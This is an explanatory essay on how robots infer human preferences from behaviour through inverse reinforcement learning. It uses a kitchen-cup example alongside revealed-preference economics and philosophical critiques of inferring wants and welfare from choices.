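# Robots that infer what people want from what they do: unforeseen actions and who answers for them

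## How a robot infers what a person wants

A robot can learn what a person wants by watching what the person does, and use this to choose its own actions. The best-known method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or transition, and represents what the agent wants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and a program finds by trial and error the behaviour that earns the most reward, whereas IRL works backwards from the behaviour to the reward function.

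The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in a short conference paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Two years later, he and Andrew Ng formalized it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists had already been working on a closely related problem. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how econometricians who wanted to estimate preferences from sequences of choices independently arrived at very similar mathematics.

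### Why designers do not write the reward down

The reward function for chess is simple: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rewards for housework are harder to specify. Nobody knows quite what numbers would train a robot to scramble an egg, an example that Rawat and Rust take from earlier work, and plausible attempts go wrong in odd ways. In a textbook case, a vacuum robot is rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up, so its best policy is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely.

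A reward function is hard to write partly because a reinforcement learner gives no weight to anything the function leaves out, as *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out. The designer therefore has to specify both the task and the much larger space of things the robot should not do. Trade-offs are also hard to specify. A driver constantly balances speed against comfort and safety, and *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as its example of a task where it may be difficult to write down exactly how to weigh the different aims.

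In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024) separate two parts of what a person wants from a feeding robot. The task reward is easy to state, since it only requires that the food reach the mouth. The preference reward covers how the food gets there, such as how fast the arm moves and how hard it presses. Preferences vary from person to person and are often hard to put into words. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) observe that even a cooperative person may have great difficulty describing their own incentives. Asking therefore does not always help, and it is often easier for people to show the robot what they want.

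### Copying the behaviour or inferring the reward

A designer can use a record of someone's behaviour in two ways. Imitation learning, whose simplest form is called behavioural cloning, trains a program to take the action the person took in each recorded situation. It does not require a theory of what the person wanted. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that would explain the person's actions, and the robot then works out its own way to earn that reward.

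The difference shows when circumstances change. In a 2018 experiment that Rawat and Rust recount, researchers trained a four-legged walking agent called the ant, then disabled two of its legs. The version trained by imitation failed completely. An agent that trained on an inferred reward function developed a new crawling gait, because "move forward" remains a usable goal for a body with two working legs, while a record of four-legged steps does not. (The theoretical guarantee behind that method is narrower than the result suggests. It covers only worlds without chance, in which reward depends on the state alone.)

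Economists want to know people's preferences rather than their habits for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied little, so past behaviour gives almost no direct evidence of what Danes would do under a lower tax. The economist Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict what would happen under other taxes. Rawat and Rust say the main attraction of this approach is that it yields predictions for situations with no close precedent.

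IRL also works at scale. Google applied it to 110 million trips in Google Maps and fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters, which captures how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. Route quality improved by 16 to 24%. In August 2026 Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published application.

How accurate an inferred reward function has to be depends on its use. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. This is enough for a robot that only has to do what the expert did. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that whether the inferred preferences are the person's real ones matters little for imitation but is crucial for a system meant to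 find out what somebody wants. A household robot that acts on a resident's behalf in new situations is the second kind of system.

### A kitchen with two shelves

Suppose a household robot watches a resident with a weak arm, whose kitchen has a plastic cup on the low shelf and a glass on the top shelf. Most mornings the resident takes the plastic cup, fills it and drinks. The technical terms apply to this example as follows.

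The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next: where the resident stands, which shelf holds which vessel, whether the cup is full. *Actions* are what an agent can do in a state, such as reaching for the low shelf or turning on the tap. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. A hand that closes on a wet glass might hold it 95 times in 100 and drop it the other 5. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each state, or how likely it is to take each action. The resident's policy might be to take the plastic cup on 88% of mornings and the glass on 12%. The *reward function* might give 1 to a drink from plastic and 0 to a drink from glass. Researchers call the states, actions, dynamics and reward function together a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only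 on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

The *value* of an action is its immediate reward plus the reward the agent can expect afterwards if it keeps acting as well as possible. Later rewards are discounted by a factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. If the factor is 0.9 and a drink with a reward of 1 comes one step after the reach, the value of the reach is 0.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, the cup example treats reaching and drinking as a single step, so the value of taking a vessel is its reward.

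### From watching to acting

The robot starts by observing the person. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) quotes Russell's original statement of the problem, in which an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) system works from measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent could sense, and a model of the environment. In the kitchen, these are a log of what the resident did on different mornings, some idea of what the resident could see, and knowledge of how cups and shelves behave.

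Deliberate demonstrations are only one kind of evidence about what a person wants. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show that a shove to a robot's arm, a press of its off switch, or a row of shoes lined up neatly by the door can each be treated as a choice from a set of options. Someone has to specify that set. When a person picks between two videos of a robot, the options are known, but when a person goes about their morning, the designer has to guess what else they could have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess may make the inference worse. The kitchen robot's designers assume that the resident could have taken either vessel, but the weak arm makes that somewhat doubtful.

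The robot next needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed link between what a person wants and what they do. The simplest model assumes that people always take the best action. This makes it very brittle, because one mistake can erase the evidence from many other choices. If the resident takes the plastic cup on nine mornings and sleepily takes the glass on the tenth, both choices must have been best, and the only reward functions left are those that rate the two vessels exactly equal.

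Most current work therefore allows for mistakes. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the following formula the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

This model, called *Boltzmann rationality*, makes better actions exponentially more likely but gives every action some chance. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing by the sum over all the options gives the probabilities. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With plastic worth 1, glass worth 0 and β = 2, the plastic cup gets exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and the glass exp(0) = 1, so the resident takes the plastic cup with probability 7.39 / 8.39, or about 88%. That probability is 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and above 99% at β = 5.

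Jeon and colleagues and Pitis give different reasons for using the Boltzmann formula rather than some other curve that rises with value. Jeon and colleagues derive it from the idea of a person who settles for good enough. Among all patterns of choice whose average reward falls short of the best by a given amount, this formula requires the fewest other assumptions. Pitis derives it from axioms, chiefly independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the relative odds of two options not depend on what else is available. If a steel mug is added to the shelf, the resident should still be 7.39 times as likely to take the plastic cup as the glass. This axiom and a few others leave the Boltzmann formula as the only candidate when there are three or more options. The cup example has only two, so using the formula there is a convenience.

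Pitis intends the axioms as a standard for designing agents and doesn't claim that people obey them. People might not, for example, when a second, identical plastic cup is added to the low shelf. The formula then cuts the chance that the resident chooses the glass from 12% to 6%, though the resident's wants haven't changed.

Explanations of the 12% also differ. Ramachandran and Amir treat it as error. Economists who use the same formula for a single choice usually assume that the person always picks the best option, but for reasons the observer cannot see. Perhaps the resident had a visitor that morning. Neither account covers a person who is still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality models a failure to get the best result, not learning, and that using it for a learner also requires an assumption about how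 the person's own estimates improve.

With a behavioural model in place the robot can score candidate reward functions, and the tool for this is Bayes' rule:

P(reward function | choice) = P(choice | reward function) × P(reward function) / P(choice)

The last factor in the numerator is the prior, which is how strongly the robot believes in a candidate before it sees the choice. The factor before it comes from the Boltzmann formula. The denominator only makes the results add up to 1. Suppose β stays at 2 and the robot considers three candidates with equal priors, then sees the resident take the plastic cup three mornings in a row.

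| Candidate reward function | Chance it gives to the plastic cup | Belief at the start | After one morning | After three mornings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic 1, glass 0 | 88% | 33% | 59% | 84% |
| Both 0 | 50% | 33% | 33% | 15% |
| Plastic 0, glass 1 | 12% | 33% | 8% | 0.2% |

After seeing a person take the plastic cup three mornings in a row, the robot can almost rule out that the person prefers glass. It is harder to rule out that the person has no preference, because someone who chose at random between the two would take the plastic cup all three times with a probability of one in eight.

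Multiplying the probabilities from different mornings is valid only if the resident's policy stays the same from day to day, an assumption that Ramachandran and Amir state. The designer also chooses the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a flat prior when the designer has no idea what to expect, and one concentrated around zero when most states probably don't matter to anybody. A realistic problem has far too many candidate reward functions to list in a table, and each requires a new calculation of the best behaviour under it. Ramachandran and Amir therefore draw a random sample of candidates in proportion to their probability. Many later systems keep only the reward function that fits the data best, now often represented by a neural network.

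When the robot acts, it matters whether it has kept one candidate reward function or the whole weighted set. Suppose the plastic cup is in the dishwasher and the resident is thirsty. The robot gives 90% probability to a reward function on which a drink from the glass is worth 1, and 10% to another on which the glass is a keepsake and using it is worth −20. Bringing no drink is worth 0 on both. A robot that acts on its best guess fetches the glass. A robot that averages the two calculates that using the glass is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so it leaves the glass where it is. Ramachandran and Amir proved that averaging is the right procedure in general. The value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy that does best on average across the candidates is the one that is optimal for their average. But the proof takes the probabilities as given, and averaging can't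 account for the keepsake if the robot's candidates don't include that possibility.

### A robot that can reach every shelf

After the three mornings, the robot's average reward is 0.84 for the plastic cup and close to 0 for the glass. The resident asks for a drink, and both vessels are clean. The robot can reach the top shelf as easily as the low one, but the resident can't. The robot has to decide which vessel to bring, and it has only seen choices the resident made with that limitation.

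Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied a formal problem in which an agent performs a series of tasks for a person. Whenever the agent does worse, by the person's own standards, than the person would have done, the person is surprised and demonstrates what they wanted. The aim is to keep the number of surprises small. In a kitchen, a surprise may be the wrong cup, but it may also be broken glass or a scald, which a later demonstration does not undo.

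As such robots move into people's homes, they raise the questions of why a robot that has learned from a person's behaviour might do something that neither the person nor its designers expected, and who has to answer for it when it does.

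## What a choice shows about a preference and about a person's good

A household robot that fetches the cup someone usually takes relies on two inferences, from the person's choices to their preferences and from their preferences to what is good for them. Economists and philosophers have disputed both since 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of consumer demand on observed choices alone.

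### What a consistent shopper reveals

Economists in Samuelson's time explained demand by assuming that consumers rank bundles of goods and buy the highest-ranked bundle they can afford, but nobody could observe the ranking. According to Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Samuelson wanted to remove such unobservables from economics and derive the same restrictions on demand from behaviour. He called this approach revealed preference in a 1948 paper.

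A shopper reveals a preference for basket A over basket B by buying A when B was affordable. The *weak axiom of revealed preference* requires that a shopper who has revealed this preference never buys B when A is affordable. Suppose a shopper spends £10 a week on yoghurt and soup. Basket A holds 2 yoghurts and 4 tins of soup, and basket B holds 4 yoghurts and 2 tins.

| Week | Price of yoghurt | Price of soup | Cost of A | Cost of B | Shopper buys |
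|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | £10 | £8 | A |
| 2 | £1 | £3 | £14 | £10 | B |
| 3 | £2 | £1 | £8 | £10 | B |

In week 1 the shopper buys A although B is cheaper, which reveals a preference for A. Buying B in week 2 is consistent with that preference, because the price of soup has risen and A now costs £14. Buying B in week 3 violates the axiom, because A would have cost only £8 and the shopper has now turned down each basket in favour of the other.

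The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time. With three or more goods, a shopper can satisfy it and still go round in a circle, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that ruling out circles of any length makes Samuelson's theory equivalent to the older one with the ranking. Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967 then made the idea usable on real data. A utility function gives each basket a number, and Afriat proved that a finite list of prices and purchases contains no circles if and only if the purchases maximize some well-behaved utility function. (A circle counts only if at some step the rejected basket was strictly cheaper.)

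The theorem also shows how to construct such a function. It requires a utility number u for each basket and a positive weight λ for each week, which is roughly the value of an extra pound in that week. For each week and each basket the shopper did not buy, these must satisfy

u(other basket) − u(basket bought) ≤ λ × (cost of other basket − amount spent)

With λ = 1 in weeks 1 and 2, week 1 gives u(B) − u(A) ≤ 8 − 10 = −2, and week 2 gives u(A) − u(B) ≤ 14 − 10 = 4. Any utilities that put A above B by 2 to 4 fit both weeks, such as 3 for A and 0 for B. Adding week 3 makes the problem unsolvable because, whatever the weights, the choice in week 1 implies that A has the higher utility and the choice in week 3 implies that B does.

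Samuelson set out to eliminate utility, but, as Beck observes, his programme ended up producing tools for deriving utility functions from choices. Economists now use these tools much as a robot uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), to predict choices they haven't observed. The two methods treat week 3 differently. With that week included, the choices fail Afriat's test, whereas Boltzmann rationality allows for the odd basket as an occasional mistake.

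### Three meanings of "prefers"

Suppose the kitchen robot's log supports the statement that the resident prefers the plastic cup. The statement may only summarize what the resident does when both vessels are there. It may describe a ranking in the resident's mind, which would exist even if the resident never had to choose. Or it may mean that the plastic cup is better for the resident.

Economists and philosophers disagree about whether the mental ranking has any place in economics. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define behaviourism as the view that talk of preferences and beliefs in social science merely redescribes behaviour. They defend mentalism, which treats preferences and beliefs as mental states that are real but unobservable, like electrons in physics. Behaviourism about economics can be a narrow thesis. In Beck's example, an economist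 uses "prefers" in a model to mean only "chooses", but is talking about her own mind when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine. Beck sees nothing incoherent in this.

Woodford (2017), in *Individualistic Welfare Analysis in the Age of Behavioral Science*, explains that since Vilfredo Pareto most economists have judged interventions by whether they improve people's lives by those people's own preferences, not by what a planner thinks is good for them. Economists infer these preferences from choices, so to judge welfare they must also assume that the preferences people reveal are identical to the ones that represent their best interests, an assumption the economists Dalton and Ghosal spell out.

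A robot's designers need that assumption too. They have a log of choices, and they promise the resident a robot that does what the resident wants and leaves them better off.

### What the chooser believed

Someone who drinks poison thinking it is water has not shown a preference for poison. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses cases like this to argue that choices result from both preferences and beliefs, so nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed. Beck discusses the milder case of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste because he thinks it is avocado cream. A robot that concluded from this that Sam likes wasabi would serve him meals he dislikes.

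People can also be wrong about what is available. The philosopher Francesco Guala imagines two men who walk into the same pizzeria. One likes it best, while the other prefers a different place but wrongly thinks it is closed. Likewise, the kitchen robot's log records that the resident took the plastic cup while a clean glass stood on the top shelf, but the resident may have preferred the glass and thought it was in the dishwasher.

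Hausman adds that people have preferences about things they can't choose. Voters prefer one candidate to another, though no single voter picks the winner, and players in game theory must rank outcomes that depend on someone else's move. If preferences were just choices, these preferences wouldn't exist. This matters for a robot that can do more than the person it works for. The resident may have firm views about the contents of a cupboard they haven't been able to open for years, but before the robot arrived they never faced a choice that could show those views.

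One could instead define a preference as what the person *would* choose if they had the option. Hausman replies that a disposition to choose one thing over another when the person believes both are available is already a state of mind.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) concedes part of this but argues that the concession does little damage to the theory. Revealed preference theorists must accept a limited mentalism about the options, describing them as the chooser saw them, but can still treat preference as choice between the options so described. On this view Sam chose avocado cream. As Beck sets out Thoma's conditions, a good description has to be consistent with what the person believes about the actions open to them, and has to include any feature they perceive whose presence or absence would change their choice. Beck objects to the second condition because the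 obvious reason a feature changes someone's choice is that they care about it, so an observer who follows the rule is in effect collecting evidence about motives.

The philosophical disagreement is real, but both positions lead to the same advice for a robot's designers. Besides a log of what the resident took, the robot needs some estimate of what the resident saw and believed at the time.

### Manners and loyalty

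The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked a different assumption, that a well-informed choice shows which option the chooser ranks higher. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he used the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two prisoners each get 2 years if both stay silent and 10 if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 20. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Now suppose both stay silent because they think it wrong to betray a partner. An observer who infers preferences from choices will conclude that each would rather serve 2 years than go free at the other's expense. Sen argued that they may have no such ranking and may simply be following a code of conduct.

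In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen calls this kind of choice *commitment*, which means choosing an act that one expects to bring less personal welfare than another available act. In his example, one boy invites another to choose between two apples, and the other takes the larger one. The first boy complains. Asked which he would have taken, he says the smaller one, and his friend sees no reason for him to complain, since that is the one he got. But the first boy would have taken the smaller apple out of politeness, and it doesn't follow that he is as happy with it as with the larger one. A robot that watches the resident take the smaller portion whenever a grandchild comes to lunch could make the same mistake each time, by inferring that the resident is just as happy with less.

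Sen later showed, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), that ordinary manners violate the weak axiom. A guest who leaves the last apple in a bowl but takes one when there are two has picked nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second. Sometimes the menu also carries information. A person who would accept tea from an acquaintance may prefer to go home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Both cases also violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the main axiom behind Boltzmann rationality.

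Defenders of revealed preference can redescribe the options, so that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples count as different things. This restores consistency, but it has a cost. If any feature of a situation may go into the description, no sequence of choices could ever be inconsistent. A robot has a more practical problem with it. The finer the descriptions, the less often any option recurs, until every morning is unique and the log gives no guidance about the next one. Somebody has to decide which features matter, and that takes some idea of what the resident cares about. (Some researchers think machines should follow norms in the first place, and not preferences.)

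The set of options can matter for welfare too. According to the economists Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, welfare estimates can go wrong because people's preferences depend on the set they are choosing from, and reports of happiness and satisfaction don't capture everything the estimates miss. A resident who chooses a plastic cup from two and a resident who is handed the same cup by a robot may not be equally well off, even though they have the same drink.

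### When people choose badly

Even a correct ranking can lead away from what is good for the person, because people make mistakes by their own standards. The economists Botond Köszegi and Matthew Rabin use the gambler's fallacy to show what detecting such a mistake requires. After a run of heads, some people will pay more for a bet on tails than for an equally good bet on heads. It is far more plausible that they care only about the money and wrongly believe tails is due, but taken literally, their choices show that they like money more when it comes from tails. To identify the mistake, an observer has to assume something about what the gambler cares about, because behaviour alone can't separate what people want from the errors they make.

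Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to keep welfare economics based on choice without assuming that people choose consistently. On their criterion, x is better than y for someone if that person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the time of day, the wording of the question or the order of the options. Where choices conflict, the criterion gives no ranking, so if the resident takes the plastic cup on most days and the glass when friends visit, neither counts as better. An analyst may discard a choice if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the situation. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left, steps off the kerb and is hit by a car coming from the right, which nobody thinks the visitor wanted.

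This caution is attractive for a robot, because a gap in the ranking gives it a reason not to act on a guess. But "never" is a strict condition. If the resident takes the glass once in a hundred mornings, half asleep, the plastic cup no longer counts as better for them until someone finds grounds to exclude that morning, and those grounds have to come from something other than the choices.

### Preferences that fit the circumstances

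Bernheim and Rangel's criterion also takes as given the choices a person has had. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed *adaptive preferences*, which people develop because of what is out of their reach. His model was the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He meant a process that people neither notice nor steer, and he distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have.

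The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and inequality. *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes women in India who had come to accept lower wages than men's, or a husband's violence, as the way things were. Nussbaum argues that such women's lack of complaint is poor evidence that they are being treated justly. She proposes asking what people are actually able to do and be.

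Disability scholars have objected that the label is easy to misuse. Many disabled people say that they value their lives as they are and would not want to be different, but an observer who is sure that disability is a misfortune can dismiss this as adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that this begs the question, because the observer assumes that disability is bad and so discounts testimony that is evidence about whether it is bad. An observer could use the same reasoning to dismiss what almost any disadvantaged group says about its own life.

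The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside because the robot's log would look the same in both. The resident with the weak arm may have persuaded themselves years ago that they didn't want the glass because they couldn't get it down, or they may like the plastic cup because it is light and they can drink from it without help. A robot that can reach both shelves can test this by offering the glass regularly. If the resident still takes the plastic cup after some weeks, that deserves a good deal of weight, though habit could produce the same result. It would be much worse for the designers to decide beforehand that nobody could really want a plastic cup.

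People's preferences soon adapt to the robot itself. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes a general version of this point about AI systems that shape the preferences they observe. It holds that satisfying an induced preference is not equivalent to the flourishing that goes with a commitment the person has thought about, endorses and can revise. Its tests, which draw on Sen and Nussbaum, are whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, and can refuse, leave or change their minds. A robot that brings the plastic cup every morning may pass none of these tests. The resident gradually stops thinking about the glass, and the robot logs each morning without an objection as further evidence that the resident prefers plastic.

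### The case for leaving the mind out

Many economists know these objections and still work with choices alone. The best-known defence is *The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005), written when some economists had begun to judge economic models by brain scans and psychological experiments. Gul and Pesendorfer allow that psychology can suggest good ideas for models, but argue that economists should test those models on choices, because economic data consist of choices. On their view, a new theory of how people decide adds something to economics only if it predicts different choices, and economists can then test it on those choices. An economist can accept this without believing that people are always rational or that they have no minds.

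In a separate argument about welfare, Gul and Pesendorfer say that standard welfare economics takes people's preferences as given and compares institutions by how well they serve those preferences. In their view, anyone who uses a different standard, such as happiness measured by a brain scan, is engaging in "a form of social activism" by recommending either that people change their preferences or that someone in authority step in on their behalf.

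Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, supports the behavioural reading. People act out of habit, impulse or duty as well as careful calculation, and psychologists disagree about the details. A theory that doesn't specify how people decide applies to anyone who chooses consistently, and researchers have applied it fruitfully even to rats and pigeons.

Thoma's main argument is about how detailed preferences have to be. Suppose a woman drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Everyday explanations cite broad desires like these. A consistent ranking has to be much more specific. It must put coffee above tea on a day without meetings, tea above coffee before an important one, and so on for every circumstance that would make a difference. Hardly anyone forms such detailed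 attitudes before choosing a drink. She therefore treats the detailed preferences as descriptions of choice, and infers the broad desires from their pattern.

Another objection to behaviourism is that it can't explain choices. If preferring coffee is just choosing it, then "she chose coffee because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection relies on the wrong theory of explanation. An account can explain choices by showing that many of them fit one pattern, without naming a cause for each.

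The critics have good replies to some of this. *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on*, a 2015 post on the economics blog Noahpinion, gives an example from finance. Stock returns are slightly predictable over the long run, either because investors' attitude to risk changes or because their expectations are irrational. Prices alone can't show which, but a survey of investors' expectations might, and might also help predict prices. So evidence other than choices can improve predictions about choices. An economics paper, *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics already makes meaningful use of such evidence, because parts of its content don't show up in any choice procedure.

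On welfare, Noahpinion points out that economists who add up people's utilities have to decide how much weight to give each person, which is also a value judgement. The post grants that, ten years on, no psychology-based measure had replaced the choice-based one in practice.

### One person instead of a market

Gul and Pesendorfer's defence is persuasive for the job they describe. An economist forecasting the effect of a tax on sugary drinks needs to know how much people will buy. The forecast doesn't depend on whether they enjoy the drinks, regret them or buy them for their children, and many individual quirks cancel out across millions of shoppers. Shoppers also still choose for themselves after the forecast is made.

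A robot that fetches, cooks or feeds does part of the choosing itself. It serves one person, so its errors don't average out across many people. If it has misread that person, they get the wrong thing, and someone with a weak arm may not be able to put it back. The robot also has to act in circumstances the log doesn't cover, where a summary of past choices helps least. Beck's coffee drinker illustrates this. If an observer sees her only on days without meetings, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea summarizes her choices perfectly. But it is a false description of whatever in her produces those choices, and it fails on the first day with a meeting. Someone who only wants a summary can ignore that failure, but a robot about to make her a drink before a job interview needs an account of what produces her choices.

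Thoma's position applies to robots better than Gul and Pesendorfer's does. She allows that we can infer what people broadly care about from patterns in their choices, and a robot could do the same. It would still need to observe choices in varied enough circumstances, and to know which of those circumstances the person had noticed.

The distrust of experts who claim to know better than the chooser also applies to robots, perhaps with more force than in economics. A robot that withheld the resident's biscuits because of a psychological theory would be practising social activism in the resident's home. Disabled people, who have long had others decide what they really want, have particular reason to resist this. But a designer can respect the resident's choices without treating them as a full account of what the resident wants. The robot should not interfere when the resident reaches for the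 plastic cup, but when it has to choose for them, their earlier choices are only evidence of what they want, and sometimes weak evidence.

### Prediction and inversion

Computer scientists have taken up the same distinction. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that many algorithms predict behaviour when their designers want to know about a state of mind. They imagine a smart pantry that learns from what its owner eats. It always reorders milk, and it finds new foods the owner likes. The owner also can't resist Doritos, so has bought only a few small bags at a time. Because the Doritos always disappear, the pantry orders more of them, in larger bags. The owner ends up eating far more than they want to, and isn't sure they would keep the pantry even if it were free. The manufacturer doesn't benefit either, because it makes money only if people like the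 pantry enough to buy another.

Kleinberg and colleagues compare inferring preferences from behaviour to using sonar. A submarine commander has only the times at which echoes return, and needs the physics of sound in water to turn them into distances. The researchers think behaviour needs interpretation too, even though it seems not to. Designers have to know how wants lead to actions before they can infer wants from actions, however much data they have.

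IRL is an inversion method in this sense, with a behavioural model in place of the physics. The model helps only if it is right. Boltzmann rationality treats departures from what a person wants as random, but temptation isn't random. Suppose a robot considers two candidate reward functions. In the first, finishing the bag is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0, and in the second, the person doesn't mind either way. With β = 2 and equal priors, ten evenings of empty bags put the odds at about 290 to 1 in favour of the person wanting to finish the bag. Neither candidate describes someone who wants to stop but can't.

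Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook. In the United States, the algorithm behind the main feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, and in India it did the same to posts by friends of another religion, even after the auditors controlled for users' interest in the content. When asked, users said they valued posts from both groups of friends equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends showed no such pattern. People scroll through a feed almost automatically but decide on friend requests more deliberately, and in a laboratory version of the task, time pressure increased the bias. The feed algorithm had apparently learned a bias from users' automatic behavior that they would not have endorsed.

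Learning from experts carries the same risk, which matters for any robot that learns from demonstrations. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift. Yet Kleinberg and colleagues know of no diagnostic algorithm that accounts for fatigue, and the training data usually don't include how long the radiologist had been working. Baseball umpires call strikes in a rough oval, though the rule book specifies a rectangle, so a robot umpire that learned from their calls would enforce the oval.

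Kleinberg and colleagues use "preference" to mean what someone would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they admit that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Gul and Pesendorfer could fairly ask why the more deliberate choice should take priority. In the pantry's case, a decent answer relies only on choice data. The owner bought small bags to limit what they would eat later. That was also a choice, and the pantry overrode it because it gave more weight to what the owner ate than to how they shopped.

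The proposed remedies also use several kinds of behaviour at once. Clicking is close to automatic, while finishing an article or commenting on it takes more thought, and a gap between these measures suggests that one of them is misleading. Companies can also survey a small sample of people about what they want on reflection, learn how the answers relate to behaviour, and apply that to everyone else. Even partial success is useful. Search engines improved when their designers accounted for people's tendency to click on whatever is near the top of the page. A pantry would likewise improve if it could only detect that an interest in Doritos has more than one possible explanation.

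In 2023 Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no formal technique that combined the best of psychology and machine learning for this purpose. Researchers have since moved towards modelling more of the mind. *MindZero* (2026) infers a user's beliefs as well as their goals from what they have done so far, and uses the result to decide how to help. Hausman's argument requires this kind of inference. It takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible mental states is unlimited and checking each one means working out what a person in that state would do. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), on inferring users' motivations, cites *The Inversion Problem*, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) cites work on the welfare economics of inconsistent choosers.

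The same gap appears with language models, which companies train partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that users asked for truthfulness more often than any other value but sometimes picked the answer with more errors. A company that trained on those choices could make its model less truthful without knowing it.

Still, asking people what they want is not a reliable substitute for observing their choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices, and another received the instructions. The copy with the choices matched 74% of the person's later choices, and the copy with the instructions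 matched 71%. Two past choices were enough to do as well as the instructions. People seem to have trouble writing the instructions, because instructions that an AI wrote in the same setting did about as well as the choices. Results varied a lot between people. About half did better with choices and a quarter with instructions, and when they had to pick one of the two agents, they picked the better one about as often as they would have by chance.

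A difference of three percentage points is small, and it measures only how well an agent predicts further choices. Some of the lotteries tested for a known inconsistency. Many people take a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but then take a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides both chances by four, so switching violates the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Ellis and Huang found that learning from choices had the largest advantage for the people who switched most often. An agent that copies the switch predicts these people's choices well, whether they have a considered taste for certainty or are making a mistake they would be glad to have pointed out.

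## Why different preferences can produce the same behaviour

Watching the resident can teach a robot only so much about what they want, even if the resident chooses exactly as the robot's behavioural model assumes and the robot can watch indefinitely. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, no amount of this data will show which one the resident has. *Identifiability* is the extent to which such perfect data would determine the resident's reward function. A wrong behavioural model causes further problems.

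### The glass on the top shelf

So far the kitchen robot's candidate reward functions have counted only the drink. But reaching up with a weak arm takes effort, and a reward function can subtract value for that effort. Suppose the robot considers two candidates. In the first, a drink from plastic is worth 1, a drink from glass is worth 0, and reaching subtracts nothing. In the second, plastic is worth 1 and glass is worth 2, but reaching the top shelf subtracts 2. A resident with the second reward function prefers glass but doesn't think it is worth the effort.

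In both cases, taking the glass has a net value of 0 and taking the plastic cup has a value of 1. With β = 2, both candidates therefore give the plastic cup a probability of 88% every morning. Bayes' rule multiplies the two beliefs by the same number each time, so a robot that starts at even odds is still at even odds after ten years of observations.

The difference matters once the robot offers to fetch, because the robot's reaching takes no effort from the resident. The robot should bring the plastic cup if the first candidate is right and the glass if the second is. Averaging over the candidates saved the keepsake glass in the earlier example, but it doesn't help the robot choose here. The plastic cup is worth 1 under both candidates, while the glass is worth 0 under the first and 2 under the second, so both options average 1.

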